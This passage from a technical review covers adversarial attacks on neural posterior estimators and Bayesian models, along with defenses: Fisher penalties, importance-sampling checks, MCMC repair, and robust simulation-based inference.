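A penalty of β = 0.001 almost eliminates the dangerous coefficient, because it acts like added noise of variance 0.002, which is much larger than the natural variation in x2. It hardly affects the use of x1, which varies a thousand times as much as x2. The attack through x2 becomes harmless, and the average loss on clean data rises by only 0.003 nats. A larger β has no error left to remove, so it makes the network less sensitive only by discarding real information from x1.

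Gloeckler and colleagues found a similar pattern on their benchmark tasks. Over a middle range of β, robustness improved greatly while the average log-likelihood on clean data stayed almost constant. They concluded that many networks fit the clean data about equally well but differ in how easily they can be attacked, and that the penalty selects the more robust ones. Past a certain β, accuracy fell sharply and robustness improved only gradually. However, a direct comparison with MCMC showed that the defended networks were somewhat further from the exact posterior on clean data.

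The researchers also derived the penalty's bias for networks that output a Gaussian whose mean is linear in fixed features of the data. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, much as ridge regression does, and inflates the covariance. The researchers state that the inflation vanishes as the number of simulations grows, but their derivation sums the ordinary loss over all the simulations while averaging the penalty, so the penalty's relative weight shrinks as simulations are added. The training algorithm averages both, so the bias remains however many simulations are used, as the paper says elsewhere.

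### Is it better to be underconfident?

When a defended network's posterior is wrong, it is usually too uncertain, which many researchers consider the safer error in science. Laplante and colleagues argue that overstated certainty can lead to misleading conclusions, whereas a conservative posterior only widens the range of possibilities. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) likewise warns that common methods can produce overconfident posteriors that lead scientists to wrong conclusions. A scientist may stop looking for the true value if the posterior excludes it.

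Gloeckler and colleagues themselves raise the objection that posteriors that are always too wide slow down learning. In the example above, a penalty of β = 0.01 has the same effect as tripling the variance of the measurement noise, so a scientist would need three measurements to learn what they should have learned from one. That may be acceptable when observations are easy to collect, but not when each one takes a night on a large telescope.

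Excess width can also mislead someone who cares about unlikely outcomes. Suppose the posterior is centred on 0 and values of θ above 0.5 are dangerous. The probability of danger is about one in four million with the correct width of 0.10, but about one in 600 with a width of 0.17. Whether this extra caution is harmless depends on how people respond to it.

### A guarantee based on rates of change

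Instead of testing particular attacks, Altekrüger and colleagues proved a limit on what any attack can achieve, provided that the network's output can't change too quickly. Their result combines the triangle inequality with their bound on the error at a single input:

D(p(θ|x), q(θ|x+δ)) ≤ Cε + [ (L + C) r + 2 / (V rⁿ a) ] × η^(1/(n+1))

*D* is the Wasserstein distance, and *η*, which must be at most 1, is the network's average error in that distance. *C* and *L* are the fastest rates at which the exact posterior and the network's posterior can change with the data (their Lipschitz constants). The simulator's density at the attacked input is *a*, and *r* is *a* divided by twice the steepest slope of that density anywhere. The number of input values is *n*, and *V* is the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1.

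The term Cε is how far the exact posterior could move. If L stays bounded, the other terms shrink to zero as the average error does. An attack can therefore move a well-trained, smooth network's posterior only about as far as it could move the exact one, at any input that the simulator has a reasonable chance of producing.

For real networks the bound is weak, even with a single input. Suppose that in the one-measurement example an attack of length 0.1 ends at x = 1, the network's average error is 0.01 (a tenth of the posterior's width), and L equals C. The exact posterior can move by about 0.1, but the bound allows a total error of about 1.0, ten times the posterior's width.

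This theorem needs L to hold throughout a region of possible inputs, but the Fisher penalty limits sensitivity only on average over the training data. The penalty can also reduce the divergence without lowering L much. In the example, when x1 is moved, setting β = 0.01 cuts the divergence from 0.50 to 0.16 nats but reduces the shift in the mean only from 0.099 to 0.097. Almost all of the improvement comes from a wider posterior. Limiting L directly would restrict the movement, but Altekrüger and colleagues note that a small L also restricts which posteriors a network can represent.

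### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A defense can stop an attack by making the network robust or by making bad inputs harder to find. To tell which happened, researchers need to test the network against an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it.

Gloeckler and colleagues gave the attacker the defended network's weights and ten times as many steps per attack as adversarial training and TRADES used during training. That is a fair basic test, but they did not report redesigning the attack for any of the defenses. There are specific reasons to do so for the Fisher penalty, which flattens the network's response around ordinary observations, where the attack begins its search. The true gradient there may be so small that the noise from estimating the divergence with five draws hides it, while the network's response could still change abruptly a little further away.

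A tougher test would use many restarts, more draws per step, and perturbations crafted against an undefended network. It should also include attacks with a different goal. Widening a posterior lowers the KL divergence, so an attacker who wants a particular false estimate would do better to maximize how far the mean moves in the parameter's own units. The comparisons with MCMC make it unlikely that the penalty's benefit is entirely illusory, but they used inputs from the same attack.

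### Later methods

The closest successor to the Fisher penalty is the training method that Laplante and colleagues proposed in 2026 to stop networks from becoming overconfident when simulations are scarce. Their idea is to minimize the worst average loss over all datasets within a certain distance of the training set. To make this practical, they replace it with

average loss + ε × √(average of ||∇ℓ||²)

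Here ℓ is the loss on one simulated pair, and its gradient is taken with respect to both the observation and the parameters. The formula comes from asking how much someone could raise the loss by shifting the training pairs. A small shift raises the loss most when it follows the gradient, and because ε limits the root-mean-square shift over the whole dataset, the worst-case shift moves the most sensitive pairs furthest. The gradient uses the true parameters from each simulation, so computing it doesn't require sampling from the network's posterior. Training takes about 1.25 times as long as usual on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU. Choosing ε adds more time. In one test, a single training run took 93 seconds, but the full procedure, including the search for a good ε, took 1,521 seconds.

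This method often improved accuracy. On the predator-prey model with 2,048 simulations, the loss on new data fell as ε increased to 0.14, then rose as the posteriors became too conservative. With only 900 cosmological simulations for training, the standard estimator was severely overconfident, while this method had the best coverage and the best predictions of the four that Laplante and colleagues compared. This supports the view that some sensitivity is overfitting, and that removing it can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. But they did not test adversarial attacks on their networks, and they left robustness to unusual data for future work.

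*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes the Fisher penalty as giving up some accuracy for robustness and aims to avoid that trade-off. Bayes' rule implies that the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, has the same value for every θ. The method penalizes a network when its posteriors for real observations violate this, which doesn't require knowing the true parameters. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards the correct posterior rather than a flatter one. However, the method is designed for ordinary mismatch between simulations and reality, and an attacker can look for inputs unlike any used in training.

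*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* offers a formal guarantee against outliers, and notes that the Fisher penalty has only experimental support. It learns a likelihood instead of a posterior. When data arrive, it replaces the usual log-likelihood with a loss that gives extreme points less weight, so a few of them can't dominate the result. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the data points from one who perturbs every point slightly. Outliers are closer to the first case, but the attacks on neural posterior estimators mostly spread a small change over the whole observation. If every point stays within its ordinary range, none is extreme enough for the loss to down-weight.

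## Can a check at the moment of answering catch or repair a crafted input?

The defenses so far all change how researchers train the network. Another approach is to test each of the trained network's answers before using it. In Bayesian inference, the prior and the likelihood determine the exact posterior up to a constant. Researchers can often compute both, which lets them compare the network's answer with what the model implies, without knowing the true parameters. An image classifier's answers are harder to test this way because nobody has a formula for how well the label "dog" fits a picture.

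### Scoring a posterior against the model

The comparison uses importance sampling. The user draws n values of θ from the network's posterior and gives each one a weight:

w = p(x|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|x)

The top of the fraction is proportional to the exact posterior density, and the bottom is the network's density. If the network is exactly right, every draw has the same weight. If the network gives too little density to some region, the few draws that land there get large weights. The sample efficiency measures how even the weights are:

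efficiency = (sum of the weights)² / (n × sum of the squared weights)

Five equal weights give an efficiency of 100%. Weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 14² / (5 × 104), or 38%. If the largest weight is 1,000 instead of 10, the efficiency drops to about 20%, because one draw has almost all the weight. With n draws, the efficiency can't go below 1/n, so it takes many draws to show that an answer is extremely bad.

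The efficiency falls quickly when the network's posterior is in the wrong place. If the exact posterior and the network's are bell curves of equal width with centres d standard deviations apart, the efficiency with unlimited draws is e^(−d²). That is 37% for a shift of one standard deviation, 1.8% for two and 0.012% for three. For posteriors of any shape, the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's is at most log(1/efficiency), so a true efficiency of 10% means the divergence is at most 2.3 nats. But the user can only estimate the efficiency from a limited number of draws, and that estimate can be far too high.

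### A gravitational-wave network under attack

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this check to a network that infers 15 parameters of merging black holes. The likelihood is computable in this field, but each evaluation requires simulating a waveform. The network usually produces its draws in under a minute, but weighting 100,000 of them typically takes less than an hour with one waveform model and about ten hours with a slower one. Across 42 real events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one.

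Dax and colleagues first tried a conventional attack, making minimal changes to real data to shift or truncate the posterior. The network's output barely moved unless they changed the data significantly. They attribute this partly to the very noisy training data, which smooth the network's response, and partly to the network's first layer. That layer starts out from the principal components of clean signals, the patterns that account for most of the variation between them, so it filters out perturbations that don't resemble a gravitational wave. Both reasons fit the earlier two-input example, where the danger came from a direction in which the training data hardly varied. But they gave no figures for the failed attack and did not remove either feature to see whether the resistance disappeared.

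An easier version of the attack started from random noise and could change it without limit. It was designed to make the network return the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational-wave signal detected. After 400 gradient steps, the two posteriors were almost identical, although the crafted data looked different from the real recording.

On the same network, the sample efficiency was 0.006% for the crafted data and 1.48% for the real event, about 250 times higher. The paper's main reported efficiency for GW150914, 28.8%, comes from a more accurate version of the network that uses physical symmetries. The researchers could not attack that version directly because its iterative procedure makes the gradients intractable.

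The check clearly detected this crafted input, but this was only one input, and it was easy to detect because the attacker did not have to stay close to real data. The formula for shifted bell curves suggests that the check would also catch a subtler attack that moved the network's posterior by several standard deviations without moving the exact posterior.

A low efficiency does not prove tampering. Of the 84 analyses of real events (42 events with two waveform models each), 12 had an efficiency below 1%. Some of those recordings contained bursts of detector noise, and one event probably did not fit either waveform model. A recording with a noise burst and no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%, lower than that of the attack. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) therefore describes the measure as a flag for out-of-distribution data in general.

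Even a harmless error can sharply lower the efficiency score when there are many parameters. A Gaussian with twice the correct standard deviation has an efficiency of 66% with one parameter but only 0.2% with 15 independent ones. Defenses that widen the posterior, such as the Fisher penalty, should therefore cause more false alarms in this check.

### Probability that the network never proposes

The weights are computed only for values the network proposed, so the score contains no information about regions where it makes no proposals. In the thrown-ball example, suppose flat and steep throws are equally probable, and an attack makes the network describe the flat throws perfectly but give the steep ones a total probability of one in a billion. A sample of 100,000 draws would almost certainly contain only flat throws, all with the same weight, so the estimated efficiency would be close to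 100%, while the true efficiency would be about four in a billion.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured this blind spot on a distribution with eight separate clusters. A sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly had an estimated efficiency of about 99% while missing 87% of the probability. Normalizing flows that had learned two of the eight clusters scored between 91% and 97% while missing 78% to 87% of the probability. Xu also proved that if a sampler is accurate wherever it makes proposals, its estimated efficiency stays high no matter how much probability it misses.

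Those flows were trained with the reversed KL divergence, which only lightly penalizes missing clusters. Dax and colleagues argue that a neural posterior estimator is safer because its loss severely penalizes giving almost no density to plausible parameters. Their argument is good for ordinary data, but the loss barely constrains the network on the unusual inputs an attacker can choose.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. Dax and colleagues found that the network's posterior occasionally had tails that were too thin, and for one real event the efficiency kept falling as they took more draws. They recommend checking whether the average weight, which estimates the evidence, stabilizes as the sample grows. This check reveals a thin tail once a draw lands in it, but it misses any peak that no draw reaches.

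Finding such a peak requires a search that does not depend on the network's proposals. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) computes the efficiency from samples of the target distribution, which here would mean running MCMC first. Xu looks for peaks from many starting points, estimates how much probability each one holds, and compares that with how often the sampler visits it. On synthetic problems, this took only a few percent of the computation used to train the sampler on a single distribution, but someone using an amortized network would have to repeat the search for every observation. Xu also proved that no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that nothing is missing.

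### From a warning to a better answer

The weights can also correct a slightly wrong answer, because a weighted average over the draws approximates an average over the exact posterior. For GW151012, another real event, weighting cut the average discrepancy between the network's posterior and an MCMC reference from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats per parameter, on a measure related to the KL divergence.

Weighting can't correct a large error. In the two-input example, the attack moved the network's mean by ten posterior standard deviations. Even the best of 100,000 draws would typically be only about 4.4 standard deviations closer to the correct answer than that mean, so the weighted posterior would still be more than five standard deviations off. The user would know from the near-minimum efficiency that the answer was bad, but would not have a good one.

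MCMC can do better because it can move away from its starting point. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, use it to repair the codes of attacked VAEs. They start from a code drawn from the attacked encoder and run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows gradients to make longer moves. The chain samples from the exact posterior for the altered image, which is proportional to p(x+δ|z) p(z). A VAE's likelihood, p(x+δ|z), is always computable because the decoder defines it.

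Their argument uses the triangle inequality again, this time with total variation. The distance between the repaired posterior and the encoder's output for the clean image is at most the sum of three terms:

- the distance between the chain and the exact posterior it is sampling
- the distance that the attack moves the exact posterior
- the encoder's ordinary error on the clean image

The encoder's error on the attacked image, which the attacker exploits, is not one of the terms. The first term shrinks as the chain runs longer. Kuzina and colleagues prove that the second becomes negligible for very small perturbations, but some attacks use larger ones.

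The table shows their results for attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result without repair, then with repair. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images, with 1 meaning identical. Accuracy measures how often a simple classifier that reads the codes is correct, and the attacks in that test targeted the classifier.

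| Task | Similarity under attack | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Clothing | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| Coloured digits, naming the digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |
| Coloured digits, naming the colour | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% |

The repair almost completely restored the reconstructions of the coloured digits but helped much less with clothing. It also consistently improved the reconstructions of digits and celebrity faces produced by NVAE, the many-layered VAE.

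The classification results are much weaker. On unattacked images, the reconstruction error improved but the classifier's accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, although the paper states that the method does not reduce performance on such inputs. The repaired codes may still be good samples from the posterior. The classifier was trained on the encoder's means, and MCMC moves the codes to regions it was not trained on. This would explain how the coloured digits could look right after repair while the classifier labelled only 16% of them correctly.

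Cemgil and colleagues' autoencoding VAE kept 88% accuracy on that task at the same perturbation size. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the earlier work because its models had about five times the reconstruction error of their own, so the gap between the methods is uncertain.

With the repair, amortized inference loses much of its speed advantage. The main experiments used between 500 and 2,000 MCMC steps per image, and most of these steps had 20 smaller moves each. For handwritten digits, 500 steps raised the time per image from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds. For faces, 1,000 steps raised it from 0.4 to 63 seconds. In a separate test on digits, most of the improvement came within the first 100 steps, so a shorter chain may often be enough.

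### When the attacker knows about the check

Dax and colleagues did not report an attack on the check itself. Their attacker tried only to produce a chosen posterior, not to keep the efficiency high. A better-informed attacker could try to do both, because the weights can be differentiated with respect to the data whenever the likelihood can. This would be difficult if the exact posterior had a single peak, since the efficiency would be high only if the network's posterior were nearly right. If the exact posterior had several peaks, the attacker could search for an input that makes the network miss one of them. Nobody has yet shown how often such inputs lie close to real data.

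An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task, because a burst of noise is enough to ruin the efficiency. The scientists would then have to use a conventional sampler instead, which Dax and colleagues report took about a week per run at production settings.

Kuzina and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the repair and tried to push the clean and attacked codes as far apart as possible after MCMC. At small perturbation sizes the attack failed, and the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images stayed about as similar as the images were. At much larger sizes, the attack turned a 4 into something that looked like a 0 or a 9. A successful repair should have this effect, because it forces the attacker to change the evidence instead of relying on the encoder's mistakes.

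The failure at small sizes could also mean that the attack was too weak. The attacker ran a new random chain after every step, so the gradients were noisy, and the researchers did not report averaging them over several chains. The way an attack computes its gradients can greatly affect the result. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) retested a defense that runs 1,500 MCMC steps to clean up an image before it is classified. Accuracy was 50% against an attack with approximate gradients but only 6% against one that computed exact gradients through the whole chain, although both attacks averaged over 20 random runs.

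That defense moves images towards those to which a model of typical images assigns high probability, whereas Kuzina and colleagues' chain targets the posterior for one particular image. The result shows that their test needs repeating with a stronger attack, but because of this difference it doesn't show that their repair would fail.

An attacker could also interfere with the repair more directly, because the attacked encoder determines where the chain starts. If the posterior has widely separated peaks, the attacker could try to start the chain in a minor one, where it might stay for a very long time. Starting many chains from the prior, as Gloeckler and colleagues did for their reference posteriors, removes the attacker's control over the starting point but also gives up the head start that the network was supposed to provide.

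### Checks without a likelihood

Importance weights and this kind of repair require a computable likelihood, but a posterior predictive check needs only the simulator. The check would have exposed the attacks in Gloeckler and colleagues' benchmark examples. However, they used it to show that the network was wrong and did not measure how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Like the importance-sampling efficiency, the check can miss a posterior peak that the network has dropped.

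Checking whether an ensemble's members disagree needs no likelihood either, but the earlier experiments showed that one perturbation can mislead all ten at once. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) found that attackers can also defeat detectors based on uncertainty about a network's own weights.

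## Would exact Bayesian inference be safe from crafted data?

If an amortized network always returned the exact posterior, attacks that exploit network errors would no longer work, but an attacker could still choose data that make the exact posterior misleading. Importance sampling, the main check in the previous section, would not detect this, because the network's posterior would match the assumed model's.

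Latz proved that exact posteriors usually change continuously with the data. This continuity gives little protection against an attacker who makes a large change to a few observations or removes some of them.

### One extreme observation

Suppose that θ has a standard normal prior and 99 measurements of it have normal noise of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior mean is the sum of the measurements divided by 100, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If an attacker raises one measurement by Δ, the mean rises by Δ/100 and

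KL = Δ²/200

With Δ = 100, the posterior moves by ten of its standard deviations, a KL divergence of 50 nats, and the shift grows without limit as Δ increases. The posterior's width stays at 0.1 regardless of Δ, so the posterior alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. A posterior predictive check would, because the model would almost never produce such a measurement.

The outlier has this effect because the model assumes normal noise. The normal log density falls with the square of the distance, so moving θ a little closer to a very distant measurement raises the likelihood a lot. A measurement at distance r from θ pulls on the estimate with strength r. Under Student-t noise with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the strength is 5r/(4 + r²). It peaks at r = 2 and then declines, so no single measurement could pull the posterior mean by more than about 0.02.

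Exact inference can therefore resist outliers if the likelihood allows for them, but an attacker who knows the likelihood can adapt. Under the Student-t model, raising ten typical measurements by two standard deviations each would move the mean by about 0.17, or one and a half posterior standard deviations.

*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* contains a general theorem about outliers for neural likelihood estimation, which trains a network to output the likelihood. According to the theorem, the resulting posteriors are not "globally bias-robust". This property concerns how fast the posterior density changes when a tiny fraction of the data, rising from zero, is replaced with copies of a single point. A posterior is globally bias-robust if that rate of change has an upper limit over all parameter values and all positions of the point.

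The theorem is too broad as stated. Its proof relies on the claim that the largest gap between two functions is at least the maximum of one minus the minimum of the other, which is false when the functions rise and fall together. The Student-t likelihood is a counterexample to the theorem, since a very distant data point hardly affects the posterior. The conclusion holds for normal noise, and the mixture networks and normalizing flows that researchers usually train have similarly thin tails.

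In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers drew 100 observations from a distribution with four parameters, for its location, scale, skewness and tails, and shifted about 10% of them down by 50. In 20 repetitions, the 95% region from neural likelihood estimation never contained the true parameters.

### False inputs to a correct model

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter a new case for which someone wants a prediction. This is called an evasion attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed two attacks of this kind. Their target is the posterior predictive distribution p(y|x, D), which averages a model's predictions for an outcome y over the posterior for its parameters, given the training data D. The attacker replaces the features x with x′, at most a distance ε away, and minimizes one of these:

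(E[g(x′, y)] − G)²

KL(p_A(y) || p(y|x′, D))

In the upper formula, g is a quantity whose average the attacker wants to control, such as the outcome itself or the utility of a decision, and G is the desired average. In the lower formula, the attacker steers the whole distribution towards a chosen one, p_A, and can therefore change how certain the model appears as well as what it predicts.

Both attacks need only draws from the posterior, so they also work on models that rely on MCMC. The gradient of the upper objective is a product of two averages, and Arce and colleagues estimate each from separate draws to avoid bias. The gradient of the lower objective contains a ratio of averages. A simple estimate of that ratio is biased, so they remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

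The simplest test is a linear regression with two features, whose true coefficients are −1 and 2, and noise of standard deviation 1. The model learns from 700 simulated cases, and the attacker wants a predicted mean of 3. This model has an exact solution, so the effect is easy to calculate. The most effective perturbation is parallel to the coefficient vector and moves the prediction by about 2.2 per unit of length. For a case whose features are both zero, a perturbation of length about 1.3 is enough. The predictive variance rises only from 1 to about 1.003, so the model remains almost as confident.

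The inference contains no mistake, because the prediction would have been right if the features really had been x′. Computing the posterior more accurately would therefore not stop the attack.

### Steering a posterior by deleting data

An attacker who can change the training data doesn't have to invent any. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can only delete or duplicate observations. Each observation X_i gets a whole-number weight w_i, and the posterior becomes

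p_w(θ|X) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(X_i|θ)^(w_i)

A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 adds a copy. The attacker can make at most B deletions and additions in total, and each observation can have only a limited number of copies.

In an earlier version of this attack, by Carreau and colleagues in 2025, the attacker had to specify an entire target posterior. Naveiro and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in the objective with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be set up to compare only selected averages. If the attacker wants the posterior average of some quantity h(θ) to equal h*, the objective is (E[h] − h*)², and its derivative with respect to w_i is

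2 (E[h] − h*) × Cov(h(θ), log p(X_i|θ))

The covariance shows which parameter values an observation supports. To lower the average of h, the attacker should delete observations whose likelihood rises with h and copy those whose likelihood falls with it. The most effective attacks in the real-data tests let the weights take fractional values, adjusted them by gradient descent with new posterior draws at every step, and rounded them at the end.

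One test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequently flooded sites had more zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). After the attacker deleted 20 samples, the estimate fell to 0.05 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.30). Deleting instead the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for the effect worked much less well.

Another test targeted a regulator's decision about whether a new home in Lake County, Minnesota, needs work to reduce its radon level. The regulator has radon measurements from 919 homes in the state. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost without it is 2,188, so the regulator should order it. Deleting the data from seven homes, all in other counties, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Data from other counties affected the result because the model uses every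 county's data to estimate the radon level in each one. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close, so most decisions would probably take more deletions to reverse.

The attacker can also target uncertainty. In a simulated regression, an attack increased the posterior variance of one coefficient more than tenfold while barely changing its mean.

Deletion is weaker than planting an outlier because the attacker can only choose which existing observations to remove. In the example with 99 measurements, deleting the five highest would typically lower the posterior mean by about one posterior standard deviation. But deletion is harder to detect, since every remaining observation is genuine. The posterior is calculated correctly, but on the false assumption that nobody has tampered with the dataset.

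These results assume an attacker who knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and, when targeting a decision, how the decision-maker values each outcome. Naveiro and colleagues point out that an analyst with the same knowledge can use the method to find out how few observations a conclusion depends on.

### Does averaging over a network's weights help?

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its own weights. To make a prediction, it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that posterior. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it harder to attack.

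*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to think that averaging over networks helps against crafted data. Suppose the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and a network fits them perfectly. Its loss is then zero everywhere on the surface, so the gradient of the loss can only point away from it. The data do not determine the network's slope in those directions. This is an extreme form of the earlier two-input example. Another network could fit the data equally well with a harmful coefficient of −10 instead of 10, and averaging the two would cancel the error.

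The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. If the data lie in a flat subspace, a tiny step perpendicular to it does not change these similarities to first order. The average prediction therefore has zero slope in that direction, even though the individual networks can have steep slopes.

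The theorem assumes infinitely wide layers, the exact posterior and data that lie in a flat subspace. It establishes protection only against attacks that follow the gradient, and it describes the slope at the data, not the effect of a larger step.

In the experiments, real networks came closer to this ideal as they grew wider. For data along a straight line, with weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the average slope perpendicular to the line fell from 0.056 with 16 neurons to 0.013 with 512. A conventionally trained network with 512 neurons had a slope of 0.123. The Bayesian networks also resisted attacks on images much better than conventionally trained ones.

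The experiments in *Attacking Bayes* gave very different results from those of Bortolussi and colleagues. The table compares the two studies' results for projected gradient descent attacks on handwritten digits. The last column shows the share of attacks that failed for Bortolussi and colleagues, and the accuracy under attack for *Attacking Bayes*.

| Study | Network | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
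|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bortolussi and colleagues | Conventional | 0.1 | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | Bayesian, sampled by HMC | 0.1 | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| *Attacking Bayes* | Conventional | 0.3 | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| *Attacking Bayes* | Bayesian, sampled by HMC | 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.6% |

The larger perturbations explain only part of the disagreement, because the later study also tested smaller ones and still found no significant difference between Bayesian and conventional networks. The study also examined the code for Bortolussi and colleagues' earlier experiments and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. Very large internal values had caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code also applied softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, twice. Correcting these and other errors reduced an HMC-sampled network's accuracy under attack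 from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%.

Another mistake was that the code averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses. An attack on a group of networks should instead follow the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. When the separate gradients are averaged, networks that the attack has already fooled keep influencing its direction, while networks that are still confidently right contribute little. The table's figures for Bortolussi and colleagues may also overstate the networks' robustness, because they come from a later revision of the paper that still describes the attack as averaging the gradients.

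Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that only queries the network, and it too was less effective against the Bayesian networks. But this attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so a nearly flat response could hinder it for the same reason.

*Attacking Bayes* does not dispute the infinite-width theorem, but it questions whether the theorem explains how real networks behave. For real networks, the successful attacks deserve more weight than the failed ones. By 2025, Arce and colleagues were citing the negative results on robustness as evidence that Bayesian methods do not guarantee it, though they described the wider question as still under debate.

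A Bayesian network might at least assign high uncertainty to attacked inputs. To test this, the researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the highest uncertainty. They averaged the network's accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that always rejected the clean images first would score 12.5%.

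On handwritten digits, an attack on both accuracy and uncertainty reduced the detection scores of three approximate Bayesian methods to between 18% and 27%, and the images they rejected were mostly clean. The HMC-sampled network scored 60%, somewhat better than chance, but only 41% on pictures of clothing. A more accurate posterior over the weights therefore improved detection somewhat, but detection was still poor.

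### A few corrupted observations or a small change to all of them

Defenses against corrupted data depend on the kind of corruption they assume. In Huber's contamination model, a fraction α of the observations can take any value, and the rest come from the assumed model. In a geometric model, every observation may have moved by up to a small distance ρ.

Small changes to every observation can move the posterior more than one large change of the same Euclidean length. In the example with 99 measurements, raising each by 0.5, half the standard deviation of the noise, moves the posterior by about five of its standard deviations, or 12 nats. Putting the same length, about 5, into one measurement moves the posterior by only half a standard deviation, or 0.12 nats.

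The small changes are also harder to undo. Measurements of θ that an attacker has raised by 0.5 look exactly like unaltered measurements of θ + 0.5, so no statistical method can distinguish the two using the measurements alone. At most, a method can guarantee that a small change to the data will have a limited effect.

### Three defenses from 2026

In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, the loss that gives extreme points less weight is a score-matching loss. It depends on the slope of the learned log-likelihood with respect to the data. The main term for each observation is

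w(x)² × ||∇ₓ log q(x|θ)||²

with w(x) = 1/(1 + d²), where d is the observation's distance from the centre of the data in standard deviations. The centre and the standard deviations come from estimates that outliers can't easily distort. Under normal noise, the squared slope grows like d², but w² shrinks like 1/d⁴, so the influence of an extreme observation fades to nothing. At d = 100, w² is about one hundred-millionth. But an ordinary observation at d = 1 also counts only a quarter as much as one at the centre, so the method gives up some information in genuine data.

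The researchers proved that their posterior is globally bias-robust, under conditions that the usual mixture networks and flows can meet. For a faster version, whose posterior is always Gaussian, they also proved that replacing one observation with any value changes the posterior by a bounded number of nats. With 10% outliers, the 95% regions of both versions contained the true parameters in all 20 runs. The faster version took 5 seconds per dataset, compared with 163 for the general method and 36 for ordinary neural likelihood estimation. The method is poorly suited to likelihoods with several well-separated peaks.

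Khoo and colleagues leave a trained neural posterior estimator unchanged and alter what it receives. Their method applies to networks that take a summary of a dataset, such as its mean and variance, instead of the raw observations. It works as follows:

1. Before any real data arrive, train a second network to predict what individual observations look like for each possible summary.
2. For a new dataset, find the summary whose predicted observations best match the real ones, measured by MMD.
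3. Give that summary to the posterior estimator.

The MMD uses a similarity score with a fixed maximum, so one observation out of 100, however extreme, has limited influence on the match.

Khoo and colleagues' robustness theorem is weaker than it first appears. It bounds how fast the KL divergence between the old and new posteriors rises as contamination begins, wherever the outliers lie. But for any posterior that changes smoothly, that initial rate is zero, just as it is at the start of an attack. The ordinary Gaussian posterior also satisfies the bound, even though one outlier can move it without limit. An intermediate step in the proof is more informative because it shows that the chosen summary changes little under slight contamination. Khoo and colleagues note that a limit on the posterior density at every parameter value would be a stronger result.

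The experimental evidence is better. With up to half of 100 observations contaminated, the method generally beat the standard estimator, although it could degrade when contamination was severe. In one test, the researchers replaced some microscope images of a protein with pure noise, and the method still substantially improved the inference. On an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting, it did worse than a competing method that models the errors explicitly. In these tests, the method adjusted the summary only after a check detected a mismatch, and moderate outliers sometimes escaped the check, which an attacker could exploit.

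*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* covers both kinds of contamination together. It chooses the parameters that minimize

minimum over Q of [ KL(Q || P)/λ + W²(Q, P_θ) ]

P is the distribution of the observed data, P_θ is the simulator's distribution, and Q is a reweighted version of the data. W is the Wasserstein distance, based here on squared distances. The method can give outliers less weight, with a penalty measured by the KL term, and then measures how far the reweighted data lie from the simulator's output.

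The constant λ controls how freely the method can reweight the data. If λ is close to zero, the method can hardly downweight any data point. For a normal mean, moving 1% of the data by 100 then shifts the estimate by 1, as it does the exact posterior mean in the earlier example. If λ is very large, the fitted model can collapse onto a single data point.

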